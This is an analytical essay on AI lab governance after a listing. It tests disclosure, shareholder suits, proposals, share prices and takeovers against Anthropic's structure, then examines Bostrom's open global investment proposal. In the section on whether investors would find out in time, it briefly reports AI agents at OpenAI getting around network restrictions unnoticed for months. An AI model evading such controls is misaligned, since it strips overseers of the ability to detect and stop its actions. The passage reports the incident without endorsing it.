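| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 49% |

The Council of Institutional Investors had asked SpaceX for equal votes within about seven years. On these assumptions, Anthropic's founders would almost certainly still be in control after seven years, and would have about an even chance of keeping control for twenty. They would keep it for less time if they left together after a quarrel, and for longer if they stayed to preserve their joint control.

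When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will gain the whole general vote, which elects three directors. The trust will still elect the other four, because its Class T share has no expiry date. Investors usually want this kind of sunset, which would ordinarily give them control of the company, but at Anthropic it would leave the trustees as the most powerful group, without the seven founders to oppose them.

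The research on sunsets also relies on share prices, which reflect what a company is worth to its owners, a narrower measure than the public's interest in an AI lab. A lab could be right to keep a dangerous model off the market even if that lowered its share price, and a higher price after a sunset could mean that shareholders had made the lab less cautious.

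## Testing whether a listing restrains those in control

Once a company lists, a founder who wins every shareholder vote still has to deal with regulators, courts and the stock market. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. A right to warn or to publish a report does not meet this definition.

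Each restraint that a listing adds can therefore be tested by asking who can use it, how fast it works and what it can stop. The table gives the answers for Anthropic.

| Restraint | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Anyone who reads the filings | Four business days for some events, up to three months for accounts | Nothing directly |
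| Liability for misleading investors | People who bought shares and lost money | Usually years | False statements, but not dangerous products |
| Shareholder proposals | Holders of $2,000 to $25,000 of voting shares | One meeting a year | Nothing the founders want to continue |
| Suits to enforce the public purpose | Holders of $2 million of shares | Months to years | Decisions that no sensible director would approve |
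| Falling share price | Anyone with shares to sell | Seconds | Plans that need new money from investors |
| Takeover | A bidder the founders accept | Months | Nothing the founders want to continue |

### Required disclosure

A listed American company publishes accounts every quarter and a longer report every year. Anthropic registered in the category with the latest deadlines, which are 45 days after a quarter ends and 90 days after the year ends. Its first annual report is therefore due by 31 March 2027. Between these reports, a company has four business days to announce certain events on Form 8-K, including a major contract, a change of chief executive, and a cybersecurity incident that the company judges material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

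No item on the list covers training a dangerous model or an AI system that disobeys its developers. Companies also have no general duty to publish everything material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A lab can therefore usually keep quiet unless it has made a statement that silence could make misleading, such as a promise to test every model before its own staff use it.

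A listing still produces far more information than private ownership does. Anthropic published the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust only when it filed to list. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), tax law professor Ellen Aprill says it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, predicts in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that listed labs will reveal even more than they must, because investors will keep asking questions and companies want their trust.

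But knowing how a lab makes decisions does not give outsiders a say in them. Sharma (2026) traced who decides whether a model is safe enough in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other developers' AI already creates similar risks. Shareholders have no role in either case.

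The SEC will not step in for them either. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to delay SpaceX's offering because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*, but SpaceX listed on 12 June.

### Liability for misleading investors

Investors can sue if a prospectus contains an important false statement or leaves out something needed to make it accurate. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and banks can escape by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For someone who still holds the shares, the most they can recover per share is

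*the lower of the price paid and the offering price − the value when they sue*.

Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had misdescribed its safety tests, and the shares had fallen from $83 to $60 by the time shareholders sued. They could recover $23 a share, or about $26 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the public offering. The company could reduce this amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

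In practice investors recover much less. Settlements of American securities suits typically pay less than a tenth of the estimated losses and usually take several years. Since *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once insiders start selling theirs in the same market. Investors who sue over statements made after the listing generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

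Even a successful suit mostly moves money between shareholders. The company and its insurers pay, so investors who still own shares partly fund their own compensation. The executives who made the false statement often pay nothing.

Liability also gives companies a reason to warn investors about everything. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk warnings, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. If Anthropic has warned buyers that its models might cause a disaster and one of them does, the buyers will find it hard to claim that Anthropic misled them, but the warning doesn't make the disaster less likely.

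SpaceX has tried to limit shareholder suits. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes a "novel and untested framework" that sends shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. The framework also bans class actions, which let many investors with small losses share one set of lawyers. If a million shareholders lose $500 each, they have a combined claim of $500 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer alone. The lawyers Law360 interviewed expect a court challenge and think the framework could backfire by forcing SpaceX to handle a large number of separate arbitrations.

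Such clauses became practical in September 2025, when the SEC announced that including one would no longer hold up a company's registration. Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* argues against that change. But earlier that year, Delaware's legislature had required companies to leave shareholders access to at least one court in the state. This appears to prevent Anthropic, a Delaware company, from copying SpaceX's scheme.

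### Shareholder proposals

A small shareholder can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Under SEC rules from 2020, they must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Somebody who bought in Anthropic's offering can't qualify before November 2027, so their first chance is the 2028 meeting. Companies may leave out proposals about "ordinary business", and most proposals are only advisory even if they pass.

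The best evidence on how controllers respond comes from Meta and Alphabet. The table excludes insiders' votes from the total. The figures are approximate, and the last row describes a typical year.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support among outside votes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (now Meta), 2019: independent chair | 20% | 68% |
| Facebook, 2019: equal votes for all shares | 24% | 83% |
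| Meta, 2024: report on AI misinformation | 17% | 54% |
| Alphabet, 2024: report on AI misinformation | 18% | 46% |
| Alphabet: equal votes for all shares | 30% | More than 75% |

Outside shareholders' support for a proposal should be calculated as a share of the votes they cast. Mark Zuckerberg held about 58% of all Facebook's votes in 2019, but many small shareholders did not vote, so insiders cast about 71% of the votes and outsiders cast 29%. Dividing the 20% cast for a different chair by 29% shows that roughly 68% of outside votes supported the change. Dividing by 42%, the share of all votes that Zuckerberg did not hold, gives 48% and hides that majority.

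Zuckerberg is still chair, and both companies still have shares with unequal votes. The proposals showed other investors and journalists how unhappy the outside shareholders were, but the controllers could safely ignore the proposals. The AI proposals also won less support than those on voting rights, so even if every share had carried one vote, Alphabet's shareholders would probably have rejected the report on misinformation.

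Small shareholders may find it harder to make proposals in future. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has let listed companies require a proposer to hold shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the votes, for six months.

### Suits over directors' duties

A shareholder can also sue directors on the company's behalf for harming it, and any money awarded goes to the company. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, brought the best-known recent case in June 2018. He challenged a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $55.8 billion.

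In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the package. She found that Musk had in effect controlled the negotiations and that Tesla had not properly informed its shareholders before they approved it. The shareholders then approved the same package again, but she still refused to restore it. In December 2025, seven and a half years after Tornetta sued, Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay. It held that cancelling the whole package was unfair to him after years of work, and awarded Tesla $1 in damages.

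Other suits against controllers have achieved more. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue nonvoting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta's directors also settled a suit over user privacy for about $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of trial. The shareholders had sought about $8 billion, and the case had taken seven years.

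The Facebook share plan is the most encouraging of these cases, because the suit stopped it before it took effect. But the suit concerned a planned transaction with a public vote and a clear loss for other shareholders. A decision to train or use a model needs no vote and may take effect within days.

Companies and lawmakers responded to the Tesla case by making such suits harder. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas and now requires a shareholder to own 3% of its stock before suing on its behalf, which would be $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion. In March 2025, Delaware changed its law to protect most deals between a company and its controller from challenge if an independent committee or a majority of outside votes approves them. Closer ties between SpaceX and Tesla may soon provide a further test. Each company has formed a special committee to consider them after Musk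 called a merger a "good idea", according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose. Under Delaware law, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its stock, whichever is less.

A listing greatly lowers this threshold. At OpenAI, which is unlisted and seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion, so almost no one outside the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and a few large funds could sue. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the listing price. A small charity's endowment or a group of a few hundred savers could qualify.

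But they would probably lose. Directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and chose something a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that heard its safety team's objections and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard.

Enforcing the rules of Anthropic's trust is much harder for outside investors. According to Sharma, an investor or group must have held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year and keep that stake until the case ends. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' special Class F share. A 10% stake would be worth roughly $79 billion, almost 40,000 times the Delaware threshold, based on the earlier estimate of about 9.5 billion Class A shares. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% requirement.

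### A falling share price

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, which makes executives poorer, makes it harder to attract staff with stock, and makes raising new money more expensive. If the share price halves, the company has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

Pressure from investors can influence even a founder with a majority of the votes, as it did at Meta. The company's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. In October 2022 an investment firm called Altimeter published a letter asking him to cut staff and spending. The next month Meta dismissed 11,000 people, and it later cut thousands more. But Zuckerberg kept investing in virtual reality, and that division's annual loss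 rose from $14 billion in 2022 to $16 billion in 2023.

Anthropic's founders may feel less pressure. A 20% fall from the listing price would cost each of them about $4 billion, but they have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so the shares they plan to keep would lose only about $0.8 billion. The company also has $117 billion from its share sales and does not need to raise more money from investors soon. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) sets out the argument that directors elected by the trust could comfortably tolerate a fall in the share price if they put the public interest first.

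Before SpaceX listed, 김 (2026) pointed out in *경영권 사수 장치 쌓인 스페이스X···상장 앞두고 기관투자자 '딜레마'* that index funds cannot threaten to sell. Pension funds objected to SpaceX's limits on shareholder rights, but the company's early entry into major indexes meant some of their money would go into the shares anyway.

Whether a low share price would make a lab safer depends on what investors fear. The price falls when a lab is careless if they fear lawsuits or lost customers after an accident, but it falls when a lab is careful if they fear that a competitor will get ahead. Harm to people who can't make the company pay does not affect the price.

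### Takeover

In an ordinary listed company, a low share price attracts bidders who think they could run the company better, so managers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to keep shareholders happy. At Anthropic, a bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Zuckerberg and Musk can also each block any sale of their companies, as can Larry Page and Sergey Brin acting together.

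A takeover can also concentrate power. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, when it had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, and later merged it into xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, because he had offered shareholders far more than advisers thought the company was worth. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public before accepting. Twitter was open to a takeover because it had no controlling shareholder, so founder control does at least protect a lab from a worse owner.

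### Would investors find out in time?

The restraints above work only if someone learns of a decision before its effects are irreversible. Investors would rarely learn in time, as three decisions that matter for AI show.

Disclosure is better at revealing a lab's caution than its recklessness. Suppose a lab's safety team asks to delay a risky model by three months and the chief executive refuses. Investors would see the release when customers did, but they would not learn of the objection unless somebody leaked it, because no rule requires a lab to publish its internal disagreements. If the chief executive agreed to the delay, investors might hear of the objection sooner, because a lab that has promised a product by a certain date has to explain why it is late.

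Investors are even less likely to know when a lab uses a powerful model internally before releasing it. The model may write the lab's code and train its successor for months while investors have no product to notice, and the lab can describe this use as research in its filings. Gadinis notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover all of its deployments and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Investors can learn from this warning that the risk exists, but not when something has gone wrong.

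A lab may not know about an incident that it would have to disclose. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents got around network restrictions inside OpenAI between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In a case like OpenAI's, investors in a listed lab would have learned of the incident about two months too late.

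Most investors might not object to internal use even if they knew about it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan depends on internal use, so someone who buys the shares is partly paying for it.

Suppose a government wants to use a lab's models to track its political opponents. SEC rules let companies leave classified information out of their filings, so investors might see only that revenue from government customers had risen by $5 billion. If the work was illegal, shareholders could in principle sue, because directors may not knowingly break the law even when that is profitable. But a government that seeks unchecked power may also be able to change the law or order the lab to cooperate.

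Anthropic was still private throughout its dispute with the American government, but the dispute suggests which way shareholders would push a listed lab. Gadinis reports that Anthropic fought to keep its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In June the government ordered it to suspend its new Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*). A federal court ruled in August that the Pentagon's label was unlawful retaliation (Allmind lists the order).

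If a listed lab were in the same position, its share price would fall with each new order, and investors who cared only about returns would want it to settle. Millions of shareholders might also oppose a government that tried to take over the company, but wanting to defend the company's property is different from wanting it to refuse profitable government work.

### Protecting investors and protecting everyone else

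These restraints do so little about dangerous decisions mainly because lawmakers designed most of them to protect people who buy shares. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's conduct harmed society and therefore the other companies in his portfolio. A Delaware judge dismissed the case because directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed the general rule in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Gadinis quotes its finding that directors of ordinary companies must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", with public benefit corporations as the exception.

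In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) found that risk warnings take up about 30% of the prospectus. They present catastrophes and lost jobs as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared the warnings with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. His register includes a study of Polish doctors whose skills declined after they relied on an algorithm.

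Suppose a model causes $50 billion of harm and the victims can recover $2 billion in court. Investors need to know about the $2 billion, but the other $48 billion matters to them only if it leads to new laws or drives away customers. An accurate prospectus can therefore leave out most of the damage.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products do to other people and which safeguards have worked. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report at least every two years on how they have served their purpose, but he finds that Anthropic's reports describe effort more than results. Lawmakers can also write disclosure rules for the public from the start. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to send emergency officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal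 use of their models. The law applies to both listed and private labs, and it covers decisions about internal use, which securities law mostly does not.

### How a listing can make a lab less careful

A listing gives a lab more money to compete with. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May and nearly twice as much in November. Altman described himself as "0%" excited about running a listed company, but he gave the same reason for OpenAI to list: "We need lots of capital." He also expected OpenAI to exceed the limits on how many shareholders a private company can have. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" because investors have paid for computing capacity that earns money only if the labs keep building.

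More cash can also make it easier to pause. Sharma suggests that boards should ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, the company would lose about $3.4 billion, and the $117 billion from its share sales would cover that more than thirty times. But if Anthropic commits the money to computing contracts, it loses much of its freedom to pause, because the bills continue during a delay.

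The pressure for revenue may also grow. According to Futurism, the technology journalist Kevin Roose argued on a podcast that slowing the release of models would become much harder once index funds and retirees own the labs' shares, though he noted that it would be difficult anyway because the labs had already raised so much money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

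Research on other industries somewhat supports this worry. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury rates at American companies with the profits that stock analysts had forecast. Rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just met or beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it easily. This suggests that some managers reached their targets by overworking staff or cutting spending on safety. Factory injuries are only loosely comparable to the risks of an AI model, but the incentive is similar, because cutting safety spending raises this quarter's profit and the accident may never happen.

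Companies choose when to list, which makes the effects of listing hard to isolate. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) addresses this by comparing companies that completed an offering with similar ones that filed for one and then withdrew, using falls in the stock market soon after filing as a largely random reason for withdrawing. The patents of the companies that listed became about 40% less influential on his measure, and many of their best inventors left. A lab that lost its best safety researchers in this way would be less careful even if nobody had decided to take more risks.

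A listing may also make executives less open. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to want fewer of them. Mowshowitz thinks this has already affected the registration statement, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The 90 pages of warnings don't necessarily contradict him, because a long list of possible risks can leave out how likely the company thinks the worst ones are.

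### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Dario Amodei wrote that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to this work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's existing models stayed on sale.

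Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), which summarizes his essay. He also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial".

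The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If the price was still near its 20 November close of $88.91, the rise added roughly $80 billion to the value of the outstanding shares.

It would be a mistake to conclude that investors valued the delay at $80 billion. To estimate the effect of an announcement, researchers calculate the abnormal return:

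*abnormal return = the share's return − the return expected from the market's movement that day*.

They then compare it with the share's normal daily movements. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, one of them a shortened session, and that is far too few to know what is normal. If the price typically moved by 4% a day, a rise of 7% would not be very unusual. The figure is also from the opening of one day's trading, and most of the company's shares were still under lock-up agreements, so a small number of buyers could move the price.

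The rise could also have other explanations. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors who believed them might have bought shares for that reason, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Others may have liked Amodei's proposed rules because the rules would also slow Anthropic's competitors. Since the existing models were still on sale, the delay cost little immediate revenue.

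The decision counts against the strongest version of the worry about listings, that a listed lab can never slow down voluntarily. It is also a small change from what Anthropic had told investors a month earlier. Mowshowitz read the October filing as saying that the company would not slow its progress unless the whole industry did. Anthropic has now delayed one training run on its own, and it is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

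But nothing suggests that the listing caused the delay. Shareholders did not propose the delay or vote on it, and they learned of it after Anthropic had decided. Pressure came from elsewhere. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The founders also control the general vote, so we cannot infer from this case what a lab with ordinary shareholders would have done.

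January will provide better evidence, because Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An extension would be more convincing if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime, Anthropic's sales had suffered and its shares were falling. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company met its own standard or gave in to commercial pressure, unless it publishes what it set out to fix and how it checked the result.

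## Opening ownership to investors worldwide: Bostrom's proposal

Stock market investors can do little to restrain a lab's controllers, but wide share ownership could divide the returns among more countries and give foreign governments and influential people a reason to support an AI company instead of seizing it or racing against it. Bostrom (2025) built a proposal on these hopes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security.

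### The five features

Open global investment, or OGI, has five parts:

1. Companies that develop AGI encourage people, funds and governments around the world to buy their shares.
2. Legal and practical safeguards make it hard for any government to expropriate such a company, meaning to take the company or most of its value from the shareholders.
3. The company has stronger internal governance than an ordinary large corporation, such as a board that meets more often and has its own staff for oversight.
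4. The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, and may become a partner in the company.
5. Countries add international agreements wherever these are useful and achievable.

Bostrom describes OGI as close to the status quo, since private companies with many investors already lead AI development. He thinks the model may be most useful as an argument against moving further away from it, such as by nationalising the labs. He offers it tentatively, as an option to compare with others, and intends it only for the period before AI far surpasses human abilities.

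Bostrom describes a one-company version of the model, OGI-1, and a many-company version, OGI-N, and does not choose between them. Competition lowers prices and limits each company's power. But a company that pauses to fix a dangerous AI system may lose to a less careful rival, whereas a single company with a large lead could take the time to fix it. That company could also charge monopoly prices and keep far more of the value its AI creates, so who owns the shares matters much more under OGI-1.

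### AGI Corp

Bostrom illustrates OGI-1 with an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. It lists on the stock market, and individuals, charities and state investment funds from many countries buy its shares. Friendly governments help it with subsidies and tax breaks, and may keep advanced chips from its competitors. AGI Corp can buy those competitors because the United States agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. The American government can still ban an unsafe product or stop the company from developing more advanced models.

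AGI Corp's shares all have profit rights, but they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Bostrom uses these numbers only as an illustration and does not say how many shares each class would contain. The table assumes that the classes contain 90%, 9% and 1% of the shares.

| Class | Possible buyers | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone in the world | 1 | 90% | 8% |
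| B | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| C | Founders and other key parties | 1,000 | 1% | 85% |

Each Class C share has 1,000 votes, so Class C holders could outvote all the Class A holders with only about 0.1% of the shares. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be $1.5 billion of stock. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but these share classes would concentrate the votes unless many parties held Class C shares. He suggests that the United States could offer Class C shares to countries that cooperate with it, for example by restricting their own chip exports.

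Foreign governments and their citizens could also buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares. In the table's example, a country that held all of Class C would control the company with 1% of its shares, while a country that held 20% of the company in Class A shares would have less than 2% of the votes.

### Protection against seizure

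Investors will pay less for AGI Corp's shares, and rival countries will have less reason to buy them, if they expect the American government to take the company once it succeeds. Bostrom suggests that political leaders should repeatedly promise not to nationalise it or impose special taxes, and ideally put those promises into laws and treaties. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries.

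A company could also place some of its data centres abroad, so that no single government could seize all its computers. This would protect the models less well, because a government that obtains one copy of a model's weights has the whole model. Each additional site also gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

Bostrom's most unusual suggestion is to give foreign governments keys that can switch off the data centres. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, which they use to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres. The computers run as long as at least four messages arrive. If five countries stop sending messages, nothing happens, but if six stop, the computers shut down. With *M* countries and a minimum of *N* messages, the number of countries that must act together to stop the company is

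*M* − *N* + 1.

This number is different from *N*, the number needed to keep the computers running. Raising *N* from four to eight would let any two countries shut the company down. This would make seizure less attractive, but would also let two rivals sabotage the company while they caught up.

The host government controls the sites, so its engineers might eventually remove the lock. The keys would make seizure slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Bostrom intends them to protect shareholders' contracts, but countries could use the same mechanism to enforce a safety agreement. This would give specific governments the ability to stop a lab in time, which ordinary shareholders lack, though those governments would still need some way to find out that something was wrong.

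### Property law and treaties

Bostrom trusts American property law more than American promises to other countries. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop, so Britain had to build its own bomb. Even when the Senate has ratified a treaty, American courts follow a conflicting law if Congress passes one later.

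Congress cannot as easily override the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions. In 1935, the Supreme Court allowed the government to cancel promises of payment in gold, and Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses when the government interned them during World War II. The president can also freeze foreign assets in an emergency.

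One of Bostrom's own examples shows that compensation can also come too late, and that money is a poor substitute for an asset the owners valued for non-financial reasons. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, after gold was found there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, a country that bought AGI Corp shares for influence over AGI would lose that influence as soon as the shares were seized, even if a court later awarded it their full market price.

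The Fifth Amendment also gives little protection against regulation. If the government bans a company from selling its best model, the shares may lose most of their value, but courts seldom treat such a ban as a taking. OGI depends on the host government's power to impose this kind of ban when a model is dangerous. Investors need to believe the government will use this power for safety and not to extract concessions, but no constitutional rule can guarantee that it will.

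### Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat

Bostrom has three main reasons for preferring OGI. OGI relies on property rights, which courts and companies have long tested. It spreads ownership and control, including to powerful people who might otherwise try to take over the company. And the existing labs and their investors might accept it. He compares OGI with three other models, each named after a famous project.

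| Model | Owners | Source of money | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGI | Investors worldwide | Investors | Uses existing companies and laws | Profits and votes follow wealth |
| Manhattan Project for AI | One government | Its taxpayers | The government has direct control | Excludes every other country |
| CERN for AI | Several governments | Their taxpayers | Countries share the results | Hard to keep models secret |
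| Intelsat for AI | Several governments | Members, who earn a return | Members' votes reflect their investment | Needs an international agreement |

Bostrom worries that a national AI project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would put extreme power in the hands of a few officials. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it after he became president. In a national project, only the government could block a dangerous plan, but under OGI a company could block it too.

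CERN is the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Its staff come from many countries and publish their results, but an AI project modeled on CERN would have to stop spies from copying its models. It would also need far more money. CERN's annual budget is under $2 billion, and Anthropic now spends several times that on computing in a single quarter. Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model can draw on private investors for this money.

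Bostrom considers Intelsat the nearest alternative to OGI. Intelsat was an international organisation that built a network of communications satellites. Its members invested, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the network. A separate assembly gave each country one vote. The main difference from OGI is that private investors could not join Intelsat directly, so members' citizens had no personal wealth at stake.

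Bostrom argues that an intergovernmental project would take longer to set up, but Intelsat is a partial counterexample. Eleven countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, and the first satellite was in orbit by April 1965, although the permanent agreements took until 1973. The United States could move fast because it led the technology and began with about 61% of the votes. China would hardly accept such terms for AI today.

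Intelsat also shows that the models can overlap. Its American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress created. Comsat sold half its shares to the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. A modern version could let investors worldwide buy shares in an AI company while an international body sets the rules.

### Is open investment more equal than a national project?

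Bostrom disputes the common expectation that a government project would share AI's benefits more equally than a company could. His calculation uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

To calculate it, line up the world's people from poorest to richest and plot the part of the total that the poorest 10% own together, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is

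*G* = 1 − 2*B*.

If a national project gives every American an equal stake, the other 95.8% of the world's people have no stake, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for that share of the population. It then rises in a straight line to 100% over the last 4.2%. The area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

Bostrom assumes that under OGI, people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own other stocks. Nobody has measured the Gini coefficient of world stock ownership well, so he starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for stocks because rich people hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks. By this measure, ownership would be slightly more equal under OGI than in a project in which every American has the same stake.

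The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the wealth figure covers only adults. Americans make up nearly 5% of the world's adults, so counting only adults would put the national project at about 0.95. Bostrom argues that taxes would widen the gap again, because many governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens.

The coefficient also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If AGI Corp were worth $1.5 trillion, a national project would give each of about 340 million Americans a stake of about $4,400. The poorer half of the world's adults have 2% of its wealth, so if ownership instead followed world wealth, each of them would own about $11 of the company. Compared with a national project, OGI would cost a poor American thousands of dollars and give a poor Nigerian about $10. The main winners would be rich Americans and the upper and middle classes of other countries.

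### Counting votes instead of money

Bostrom claims that OGI would divide both influence and money more equally than a national project. This would be plausible if every share had one vote, but less plausible if seven founders held 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the remaining votes were distributed like world stock ownership.

Seven people among eight billion take up almost no width on the graph. For everyone else, the curve keeps its shape but rises only to 49.9% instead of 100%, so the area under it shrinks in proportion. If *c* is the controllers' fraction of the votes and *g* is the coefficient for everyone else, then

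*G* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range, the result is 1 − 0.499 × 0.09, or about 0.955.

| Distribution of votes | Gini coefficient | Who can win a vote without anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All votes follow world stock ownership | 0.91 | A coalition of large shareholders |
| Seven founders have 50.1% | 0.955 | The seven founders |
| Every American has an equal vote | 0.958 | A majority of American voters |
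| One person has 82.4%, like Musk at SpaceX | 0.984 | That person |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share an amount. This works for money, because someone with half the money gets half the benefit, but in a vote the majority gets its way completely and the minority gets nothing. A company that seven people control gets almost the same Gini score as a democracy of 340 million. If the founders' share of the votes fell from 50.1% to 49.9%, the coefficient would change by only about 0.0002, but the other shareholders could now outvote them.

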